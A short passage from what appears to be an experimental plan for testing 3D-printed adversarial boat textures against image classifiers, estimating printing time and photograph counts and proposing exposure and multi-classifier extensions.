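Photographs of the same boat aren't independent, so the table assumes seven textures and 12 positions for each, which is still optimistic. Printing the 28 boats would take almost six days on one printer, at five hours per boat. The photography would take less effort than in the camouflage tests by Lou and colleagues, who took about 1,200 images for each of six methods.

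Two additions would take little extra work. Taking each photograph at three exposures would raise the total to 4,032 photographs and show how much of the lost strength comes from clipping. Running these photographs through several classifiers would show whether the same mismatch (gloss, shadows or colour errors) weakens the attack most on all of them or only on the model that the attacker optimised against.
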